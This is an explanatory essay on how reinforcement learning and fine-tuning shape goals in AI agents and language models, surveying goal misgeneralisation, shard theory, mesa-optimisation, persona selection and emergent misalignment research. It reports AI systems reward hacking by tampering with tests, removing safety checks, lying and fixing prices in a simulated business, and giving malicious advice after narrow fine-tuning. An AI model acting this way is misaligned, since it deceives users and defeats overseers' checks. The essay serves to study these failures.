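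The number 10 appears only in the update. Afterwards the agent has two new weights, and neither represents reward. A common refinement called PPO adds a critic, which learns to predict future reward and helps train the actor, the part that chooses actions. The critic's predictions do represent something about reward, but the actor can run without them once training ends.

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued from this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that methods like REINFORCE and PPO will not usually produce a "reward optimizer". He defined this as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and gripping it. If the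 robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. A robot that cares about tidying and understands its training would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could replace that goal with a different one.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not specifically favour agents that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for fitness without making them want it.

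Another objection is that Turner's argument covers too few algorithms. The forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of them. AIXI, for example, is defined to maximise reward. Turner limits his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He also accepts that an agent that pressed the button by chance early in training would learn to press it again. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that such agents will seek reward by default, but the update rule doesn't prevent them from doing so.

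### An internal optimiser or many influences

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) proposes one theory of what training produces. Training searches through possible networks for one that performs well. The network it finds may be a mesa-optimiser, which searches through possible plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the network. This internal objective may differ from the one used in training, and making the two match is the problem of inner alignment.

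*Institutional AI* (2026) restates the reasons for expecting mesa-optimisers. A short search procedure can generate complicated behaviour, so it is more compact than a table listing the right response to every situation. Tasks that require planning also favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues called their own work speculative and noted that a network that isn't an optimiser might not pursue its objective to a harmful extreme.

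Turner and Quintin Pope developed a different theory, initially to explain human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner worked, describes values as influences on decisions that are active only in certain contexts. For example, when a friend's smile triggers reward in a person's brain, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time this creates an influence towards friendship that is active in similar situations. The forum's page on *shard theory* applies the same idea to artificial networks and calls each influence a shard. Critics have asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons can move between shards. Until the theory has a mathematical definition, it will be hard to tell which results would refute it.

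An agent in a maze may sometimes seek cheese and sometimes a corner. If it is a mesa-optimiser, it would compare plans by a single objective, so changing that objective should redirect all its planning. According to shard theory, the goals of reaching the cheese and the corner influence the agent separately, and a researcher could weaken one without removing the other. A network could also have features of both, with a shared planning ability that serves different goals in different situations.

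### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, and so earns little reward. An agent that gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead.

They trained most of their agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, then changed something that had been constant in training:

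| Game | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

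In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles and earns reward only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further.

Even the agent trained with every coin at the end of the level missed fewer coins than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. It may have been slightly attracted to coins, but there may be a simpler explanation. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent had a small advantage over a baseline, which the paper suggests came from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the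 agent to find coins anywhere.

An agent that goes to the end of the level may have learned either to move right or to reach the end wall. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic, however, predicted the most reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its predictions. The same training process and reward had therefore produced an actor that moved right and a critic that valued the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

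The keys and chests agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training, keys were scarce, so collecting them all was a good strategy. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way for them. It sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected. Collecting keys, an instrumental goal, guided the agent's behaviour even where it no longer served the reward, much as Singh and colleagues' simulated agent would keep drinking after the food had gone.

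These tests can mislead if an agent reaches an object by accident. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that even a randomly moving agent usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. The study used small mazes without dead ends to remove other differences between the objects. It plotted each agent's preferences together with its capabilities, because goal misgeneralisation depends on how the two interact.

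Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by fixed responses to what is in front of it. When a simulated agent in a simple grid kept going to the old location of its goal, the goal explanation made its path about eight million times as probable as the fixed-response explanation did (e^(−14.1) compared with e^(−30)). For an agent that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered, the fixed-response explanation was more probable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the definition only semi-formal, because it doesn't specify how low the reward has to be.

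### Why one set of training data fits several goals

The agent at the fork shows why training can leave its goal undetermined. If the coin is always on the right, the agent's behaviour depends only on the sum of its two weights. With a sum of 5, it goes right 99.3% of the time, however the sum is divided:

| w_coin | w_right | Reaches a coin on the right | Reaches a coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
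| 5 | 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

More levels of the same kind would not distinguish these agents. What they learn depends on what is easiest for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. For example, moving right may be easier to learn than recognising a small coin.

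The update rule also suggests why a few unusual levels can have a large effect. When the agent with equal weights finds a coin on the right, each weight rises by only 0.007, because the agent was already almost certain to go right. If it finds a coin on the left, w_coin rises by 0.5 and w_right falls by 0.5, changes about 75 times as large. But the agent in the last row would hardly ever go left, so it would rarely find the coins that would correct its weights.

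*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this problem mathematically. Suppose the coin is on the left in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes right still gets 99% of the possible reward, so a training process that accepts anything close to the highest average may stop there. The paper proposes minimising the agent's largest regret across levels, where regret is the gap between the best possible result in a level and the agent's own. An agent that always goes right gets no reward when the coin is on the left, so its largest regret is as high as possible, however rare those levels are. The paper proves that, in its formal setting, even approximately minimising the largest regret rules out goal misgeneralisation. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training, but they didn't always find the policy with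 the smallest maximum regret.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black diamond, in mazes. Most were trained first on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes the agent had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

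The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, and used the difference between two scores to predict how often an agent would choose one object over the other. For pairs not used to fit the scores, this method correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time. Nothing in training had rewarded this consistency, so the result supports the as-if reading, at least approximately. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco's agent had followed colour, so which feature matters more seems to depend on the network and the images.

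Brown and Young then built a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises these values until they add up to a target, and the values of more noticeable features rise faster. Suppose the target is 5 and shape gains four times as much value as colour. An agent trained on black diamonds will value "diamond" at 4 and "black" at 1. A red diamond is then already worth 4 to the agent, so training on red diamonds adds only 1 more. This raises "diamond" to 4.8 and "red" to 0.2, while "black" stays at 1. The agent should choose a black cross over a red cross about 69% of the time (σ(1 − 0.2)), even though it trained on red objects last.

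The experiments showed the same general pattern, in which goals from early training persisted and an existing preference for one feature of an object weakened learning about its other features. The full model used 57 constants fitted to 298 agents, some of which were trained with distracting objects. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it still predicted the choices of agents trained on two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture the effects of order correctly. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

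Values that add up feature by feature only summarise an agent's choices. They don't show that the agent has shards, because a mesa-optimiser with a single objective that gave weight to both shape and colour could make the same choices.

### Editing a maze agent's cheese signal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal workings of one of Langosco's agents. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two.

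The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the corridors. A planner trying to reach the cheese as quickly as possible would ignore straight-line distance and consider the number of steps. The effect of straight-line distance fits an influence that becomes stronger when the cheese appears close.

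Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 halfway through the network, that tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, even when the cheese was elsewhere.

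They also recorded how the network's activity changed when cheese was added to a maze. Subtracting this pattern made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and adding a similar pattern for the corner made it more likely to go there. Using both at once produced both effects. This favours shard theory, because the two attractions seem partly separate and depend on the situation. However, Turner supervised the study. The team also chose this network because it misgeneralised, so it may not be typical.

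The edits may also have changed what the agent perceived instead of what it wanted. Raising an activation had much the same effect as moving the cheese, and subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding it. Adding the pattern did not make the agent seek cheese more, as strengthening a desire for cheese should have. Moving the real cheese also redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

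### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Better evidence for learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. One type of network that plays Sokoban, called a DRC, processes each image several times before it moves. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure, but it solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move.

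In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used the network's activity to predict, with over 90% accuracy, where it would push boxes up to 50 steps later. The agent sometimes walked in circles before a push that it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that it had learned to circle to gain time for planning.

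*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that such plans affect behaviour. The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. When they edited the plan for the agent's own movements, it took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited. Edits to plans for pushing a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels. Random edits of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time on average. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the time these plans became readable.

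Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism:

1. The network marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. Learned connections extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A wall or other obstacle sends a negative signal back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
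4. When paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the others.

When the researchers stopped 59 channels that store these paths from carrying information between steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing this to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers found similar structures in four other networks they trained separately.

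These findings favour the theory of mesa-optimisation over the idea that such agents only learn reactions to what they see. But a mesa-optimiser must also compare plans by an objective of its own. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none, though they had low confidence that no such comparison exists. Competition between paths could select a plan without giving any complete plan a score. The agent's apparent goal, getting boxes onto targets, is also what it was rewarded for, so this is not an example of the mismatch between goal and reward that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

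### What small agents can't settle

Small agents are good for testing causes because researchers can change one feature of training, retrain the agent and repeat the test. The CoinRun result with 2% of coins moved would be hard to obtain for a system that took months to train. But these networks are tiny. Brown and Young's agents had 4.8 million parameters, Mini's maze agent had 3.5 million and the Sokoban agent in the 2024 study had 1.29 million. These studies show that goal misgeneralisation, context-dependent goals and learned planning can occur, but not how common each is in larger systems.

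These experiments also don't test Turner's main claim directly. An agent that runs past a coin hasn't learned the intended goal, but it could hardly have chosen reward for its own sake, because nothing in its world represented reward separately from the game. A researcher could add a visible counter that rises with each reward during training, then test the agent with a coin that no longer moves the counter and a new button that does. If the agent understood what the button did and still took the coin, that would support Turner's claim. If it pressed the button, its goal might be either reward or just a higher number on the screen.

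An agent that starts with random weights would first have to learn what a counter is. A language model learns about rewards, training and cheating from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so that later training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner wrote in 2025 that he had not understood this when he made his original argument.

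## How training gives language models their goals

A language model learns from text that includes many descriptions of people and machines pursuing goals before anyone rewards it for completing tasks. Its goals could come from that text, from the rewards, or from whoever writes its prompt.

### One assistant, from text to task

Suppose a company builds an assistant for programmers, and a user later tells it that a payment program fails two of its tests and asks for help.

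After pretraining alone, the network might follow the user's message with a complaint from someone who has the same problem, a patient explanation, or a joke about deleting the tests. To predict such text well, it needs some representation of what writers and characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. A network that didn't represent David's ambition would predict the story badly. Pretraining therefore teaches the network to imitate characters with a wide range of goals, but doesn't train it to favour David's goals over Linda's.

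In fine-tuning, developers train the network on conversations between a user and an assistant. They make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely, so patient explanations become the default. Heylighen points out that human feedback would be far too slow to teach a model everything it knows, because people would have to approve or reject too many answers. Fine-tuning mostly uses what the network has already learned from prediction. Developers can even change the assistant's behaviour without showing it examples of the new behaviour. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

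The company then uses reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding the assistant whenever the automated tests pass. This strengthens whatever led to a pass. The assistant may learn to look for the cause of a fault and keep trying after a failure. It may also learn to delete the failing tests, or to write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, because it earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. According to the formula for a predictor tuned by reward, light tuning mainly changes how often the model gives answers it already sometimes gave. Long training can build up methods that were very rare at first.

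Finally, the prompt supplies the immediate goal. One user might ask an assistant to fix a program, while another might ask it to find ways to break the same program. When testers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The prompt explains why it pursued profit, but we need to look at its training to explain why it was willing to lie.

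### The assistant as a selected character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic propose that an AI assistant is best understood as a character. During pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, describes the Assistant before this later training as pure roleplay and claims that the basic picture stays the same afterwards. The idea predates its name, and Marks and colleagues credit several earlier writers.

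On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious. Developers then train it on an ordinary coding request answered with code that contains a hidden security flaw. If a malicious assistant would write such code 50% of the time and a conscientious one 1% of the time, the odds fall to 99 to 50. A second such example brings them to 99 to 2,500, or about a 96% chance that the Assistant is malicious. But if the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to provide it, and the odds would hardly change.

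The strictest version of this view treats fine-tuning as only this kind of updating. Marks and colleagues think that is somewhat too strong. They make the weaker claim that the Assistant's traits explain much of what an AI assistant does, so developers should ask what kind of character would give an answer before they reward it.

An alternative to the persona account is that enough training on outcomes creates new goals, such as a desire for reward itself. The two views differ on how a model will generalise. If training selects a character, teaching the model one habit should also bring out other habits of the kind of person who has it. If training creates a desire for reward, the model should seek reward in new situations, regardless of what kind of person would do so.

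### Insecure code and bad advice

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed a desire to harm people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and tested whether it occurred only with code. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked every copy the same 44 questions. A second model graded the responses, counting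 a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the correct answers never did. For example, when the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect isn't just a loss of safety training.

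Wang and colleagues then replaced the written examples with reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers. This also made the model broadly misaligned, even though the rewards were only numbers and gave it no misaligned text to imitate. The researchers infer that the network already had some representation of a misaligned character, which training could easily bring out. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona.

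The persona account explains these results better than two alternatives, because someone who deliberately gives dangerous advice about brakes is more likely than most people to recommend other crimes. The results are hard to explain if training only strengthens the exact behaviour it rewards. They also don't fit a simple desire for reward, since nobody had rewarded suggestions of bank robbery.

But most of the test questions were requests for advice or opinions. A model can talk like a villain without steering towards any outcome, just as it can rank outcomes without working harder for the ones it prefers. The experiments show that narrow training can change a model's general character, but they give less evidence about what the model would do during a long task.

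The change was also partial and easy to reverse. The model trained on insecure code still gave harmless answers to most questions. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Although its misalignment had mostly gone, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

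### When someone asks for the bad behaviour

As a control, Betley and colleagues also trained a model on answers containing insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the original effect depended on what writing the code implied in context, not just on the code being insecure.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this control into a training method. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example, then removed it before testing. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one of three sets of examples: insecure code, reward hacking, or statements of unpopular taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three sets made the model broadly misaligned when the sentence was left out. Adding it almost eliminated this effect,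 while the models still learned the narrow behaviour shown in the examples.

The effect depended on the sentence's meaning. A more specific prompt, which said that the model's code often contained subtle errors, also prevented the misalignment. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters, so adding just any text at the start was not enough.

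The result for unpopular taste is harder to interpret. Disliking popular music isn't evil, and training on popular tastes didn't cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nevertheless inferred malign intent from the examples, but it may instead have inferred a contrarian character who gives provocative answers to everything. The persona account is compatible with either explanation, which makes it harder to refute. A stronger test would have people predict, before training, which other traits a model will pick up from a set of examples.

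A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, explains the method without mentioning characters. Training moves a trait towards the level that earns the most reward, so it changes the model less when the trait is already close to that level. Suppose flattery earns the most reward at a level of 0.9, and the model starts at 0.1. Training without a special prompt must add 0.8, but if a prompt that asks for flattery has already raised the level to 0.7, training adds only 0.2. If the whole change carries over to ordinary conversations, the model trained without the prompt flatters at a level of 0.9 there, and the model trained with it at 0.3. On this explanation, prompts that elicit the bad behaviour more strongly should give better protection, and the experiments supported that.

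The two explanations are compatible. The prompt can reduce the pressure to change because it gives the model a reason for the answer that doesn't involve its character. But the pressure explanation would also apply to a trait that no human character has, so it is more general.

Inoculation may also hide a trait instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues easily elicited misaligned answers from their inoculated models with other system prompts, including a short one that only described the kind of code the model writes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes evidence that harmless prompts can trigger this misalignment if they resemble the training prompt, even when standard tests find nothing wrong. It proposes using the elicitation prompt for most of the data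 and keeping a small set of clean examples without it, so that the model also learns how to behave in ordinary conversations.

A model can thus have different, fairly stable dispositions in different contexts. To describe its goal system, we need to know which contexts activate which dispositions, much as shard theory proposes for smaller agents.

### Finding character traits inside a network

If fine-tuning selects a character, there should be something inside the network that represents that character, and changing it should change behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. They proceeded as follows:

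1. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processed pretraining text, which gave them about 2.1 million features.
2. They compared the activity of each feature before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most on the test questions.
3. They added each of these features to the original model's activity to see whether its answers became misaligned, and subtracted them from the misaligned models to see whether their answers improved.

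Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential one was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

Several of the other features represented sarcasm. These features were more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in those trained on subtly wrong advice, and the former also gave more absurd answers. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control. The kind of wrong answer used in training influenced which character emerged, and the models did not all share one villainous character.

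In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar mechanism in four open-weight models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Adding a single feature to an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to the influential features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

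In these experiments, researchers changed an internal representation and the model's behaviour changed with it, which is causal evidence that the utility probes did not provide. The representations come at least partly from human text. But the method favours that result, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining activity is good at finding features that existed in pretraining and may miss ones that later training created. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that inherited features may also be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may notice them more often. Studies that compare models directly have found some features that appear only after later training, such as ones for refusing requests. In one study these made up less than 1% of the total, though a small number of features could still matter a great deal.

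The default Assistant also seems to come partly from pretraining. In 2025 Christina Lu and colleagues identified a direction in networks' activity that runs from the Assistant to characters very unlike it. The same direction existed before post-training, when it represented helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant end, after which it behaved less like an assistant. This fits the claim that fine-tuning moves a network to a position among characters it had already learned.

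### What models learn from successful cheating

The programming assistant's developers wouldn't knowingly train it on insecure code, but they could accidentally reward it for cheating, because a hack can sometimes pass automated tests. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking in the company's own training environments had led to emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues compared two versions of o3-mini trained on the same kind of programming tasks. The version trained with a weak grader, which missed changes to the tests, cheated about 80% of the time by the end of training. The version trained with a strict grader almost never cheated. Because the tasks were the same, comparing these versions isolates the effect of rewarding cheating better than comparing unrelated models would.

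Both versions scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. But the version that had learned to cheat was more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have. It was also more likely to remove safety checks when they conflicted with another objective, such as making a program more efficient. During training, it became more likely to give such false answers, while the honest version became less likely to do so. GPT-4o showed similar changes after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of hacking.

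So this model became less honest without becoming broadly malicious. One possible explanation, based on the persona account, is that training selected a character who cuts corners. Another, based on reward-seeking, is that the model learned to put the score first and treated safety checks as an obstacle. Researchers could test these explanations with a task in which cheating is impossible and a high score takes a lot of tedious work. A corner-cutter should give up early, while a reward-seeker should do the work.

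Further evidence comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), in which misalignment rose when models began to hack during reinforcement learning, but not in runs that never learned to hack. When the training prompt presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, models that hacked scored almost the same on tests of misalignment as models that never did. The prompt's description of hacking didn't affect the reward, so the description should have made little difference if hacking produced misalignment only by creating a desire for reward. The description should matter if hacking is evidence of a bad character only when the character believes it is cheating.

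The same study then tried to give models this belief in advance, by training them on invented documents which said that reward hacking was compatible with being aligned. The models expressed the belief much more often, defended it in debate, and judged their own hacks more favourably. But instilling the belief did not prevent emergent misalignment when they learned to hack.

This is a problem for the simplest persona account, on which sincerely believing that hacking is acceptable should make the hacking innocent. Perhaps the models had learned to state the belief without applying it to their own training. An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that bringing up a learned fact in each training example helps a model apply it. They first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Putting "You are Bob" before later examples in capitalised Spanish stopped the model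 from learning to speak Spanish generally, though it still learned to write in capitals. A similar prompt, based on a character called Alice who writes in capitals, worked less well, so we can't yet predict when a belief learned in training will influence what a model learns next.

### Goals that belong to no character

Even if personas explain much of a model's behaviour, longer reinforcement learning could add goals that no persona has. Networks that start with random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at superhuman level without any human games to imitate, so the aim of their play came from reward alone.

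Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models might still rely on personas. Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, and reusing a character that already knows how to pursue goals may be easier than building another source of goals. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn encryption methods that were rare in their pretraining. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Both studies tested abilities, and a model could acquire a new ability while keeping its old goals.

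Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what might have goals besides the Assistant character. At one extreme, the network is like a neutral operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network is an alien agent, often drawn as a monster called a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, training might create a simple mechanism for choosing among characters.

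Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to usually simulate Alice but switch to Bob when asked about those Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know, but the system as a whole would be deceiving the user. Similarly, a network trained to keep users talking might learn to pick whichever character each user finds most engaging, even if none of those characters cares about engagement.

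One experiment suggests that a model's preferences can influence text it writes outside the Assistant's turns. Researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers and one it usually avoids. In one example, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it usually favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the pretrained model it was based on gave each result a probability of about 50%.

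The experiment is evidence that the trained network is not a neutral predictor of text. It doesn't show that the network has goals separate from the Assistant's, because the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. The model may also have learned to avoid any text likely to lead to harmful instructions. Repeating the experiment with two harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant prefers, would help rule out this second explanation.

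The authors say they haven't noticed the persona account becoming less accurate during 2025, although developers greatly increased reinforcement learning that year. This is their impression from using the account in their work, and they are unsure whether it will last. They expect more post-training to create more opportunities for goals that don't come from personas. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved somewhat like reward-seekers, since they carried out large projects aimed at an automated scorer. But they could also have been playing the part of a contestant determined to pass.

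The result of reinforcement learning depends partly on the starting model. When Wang and colleagues rewarded bad answers, versions of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Earlier safety training had made little difference to GPT-4o when it learned from supervised examples instead. They suggest this is because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so its existing character affects which behaviour training can strengthen.

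### Heylighen on acquired preferences

Heylighen concludes that language models have "acquired preferences rather than inherent values". He holds that only a system that maintains itself can have inherent values. Language models learn their preferences from human text and feedback, and get their goals from users. He calls such systems allotelic, meaning that their goals come from someone else. He adds that developers and customers select AI systems for usefulness, which should make them submissive and more likely to flatter people than to seek power over them.

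The experiments support the first part of this view. They trace important traits to pretraining and show that a user's request can set a model's goal and change what it learns from an example. They also fit his claim that a model can hold different and inconsistent values depending on the prompt.

The evidence counts against Heylighen's confidence about what values models will learn from their training. He argues that they give ethical answers by default because authors usually condemn murder and theft. But authors also write convincing murderers and thieves, and training a model on a few thousand bad answers about cars was enough to make it more like them. Heylighen also thinks a language model would never suggest making paperclips out of people, except perhaps because it had read about Bostrom's thought experiment. But when researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a warning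 to itself not to reveal its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so this doesn't show that Claude had one. It does show that a model can draw on fiction and commentary about AI when it has to decide what an AI would want.

Selection for usefulness is also less reassuring when an automated grader judges what is useful. The weak grader rewarded o3-mini for tampering with tests, which no honest user would have called useful. The model then removed safety checks while pursuing a goal that came from the user. That goal was allotelic in Heylighen's sense, but the means the model chose were still dangerous.

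Whether a model has goals of its own depends partly on what "own" means. If it means goals that serve the agent's self-maintenance, Heylighen is right about the models in these experiments. For predicting behaviour, it is more useful to call a goal a model's own if it keeps guiding what the model does when the prompt changes. Safety-trained models keep refusing some requests across a wide range of prompts, and there is evidence that a model's existing values can influence how it responds to further training. Such dispositions are in the network's weights and don't depend on the latest user.

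That is still less than a lasting project like one a person might have. To look for such a project, researchers could give many copies of an agent time, tools and no assigned task, start each with a different harmless conversation, and see what they do. If the copies kept working towards the same outcome, found ways around obstacles and returned to it after interruptions, the goal would be hard to attribute to their prompts. They could then repeat the experiment with versions saved before and after reinforcement learning to find out which stage of training produced the goal.
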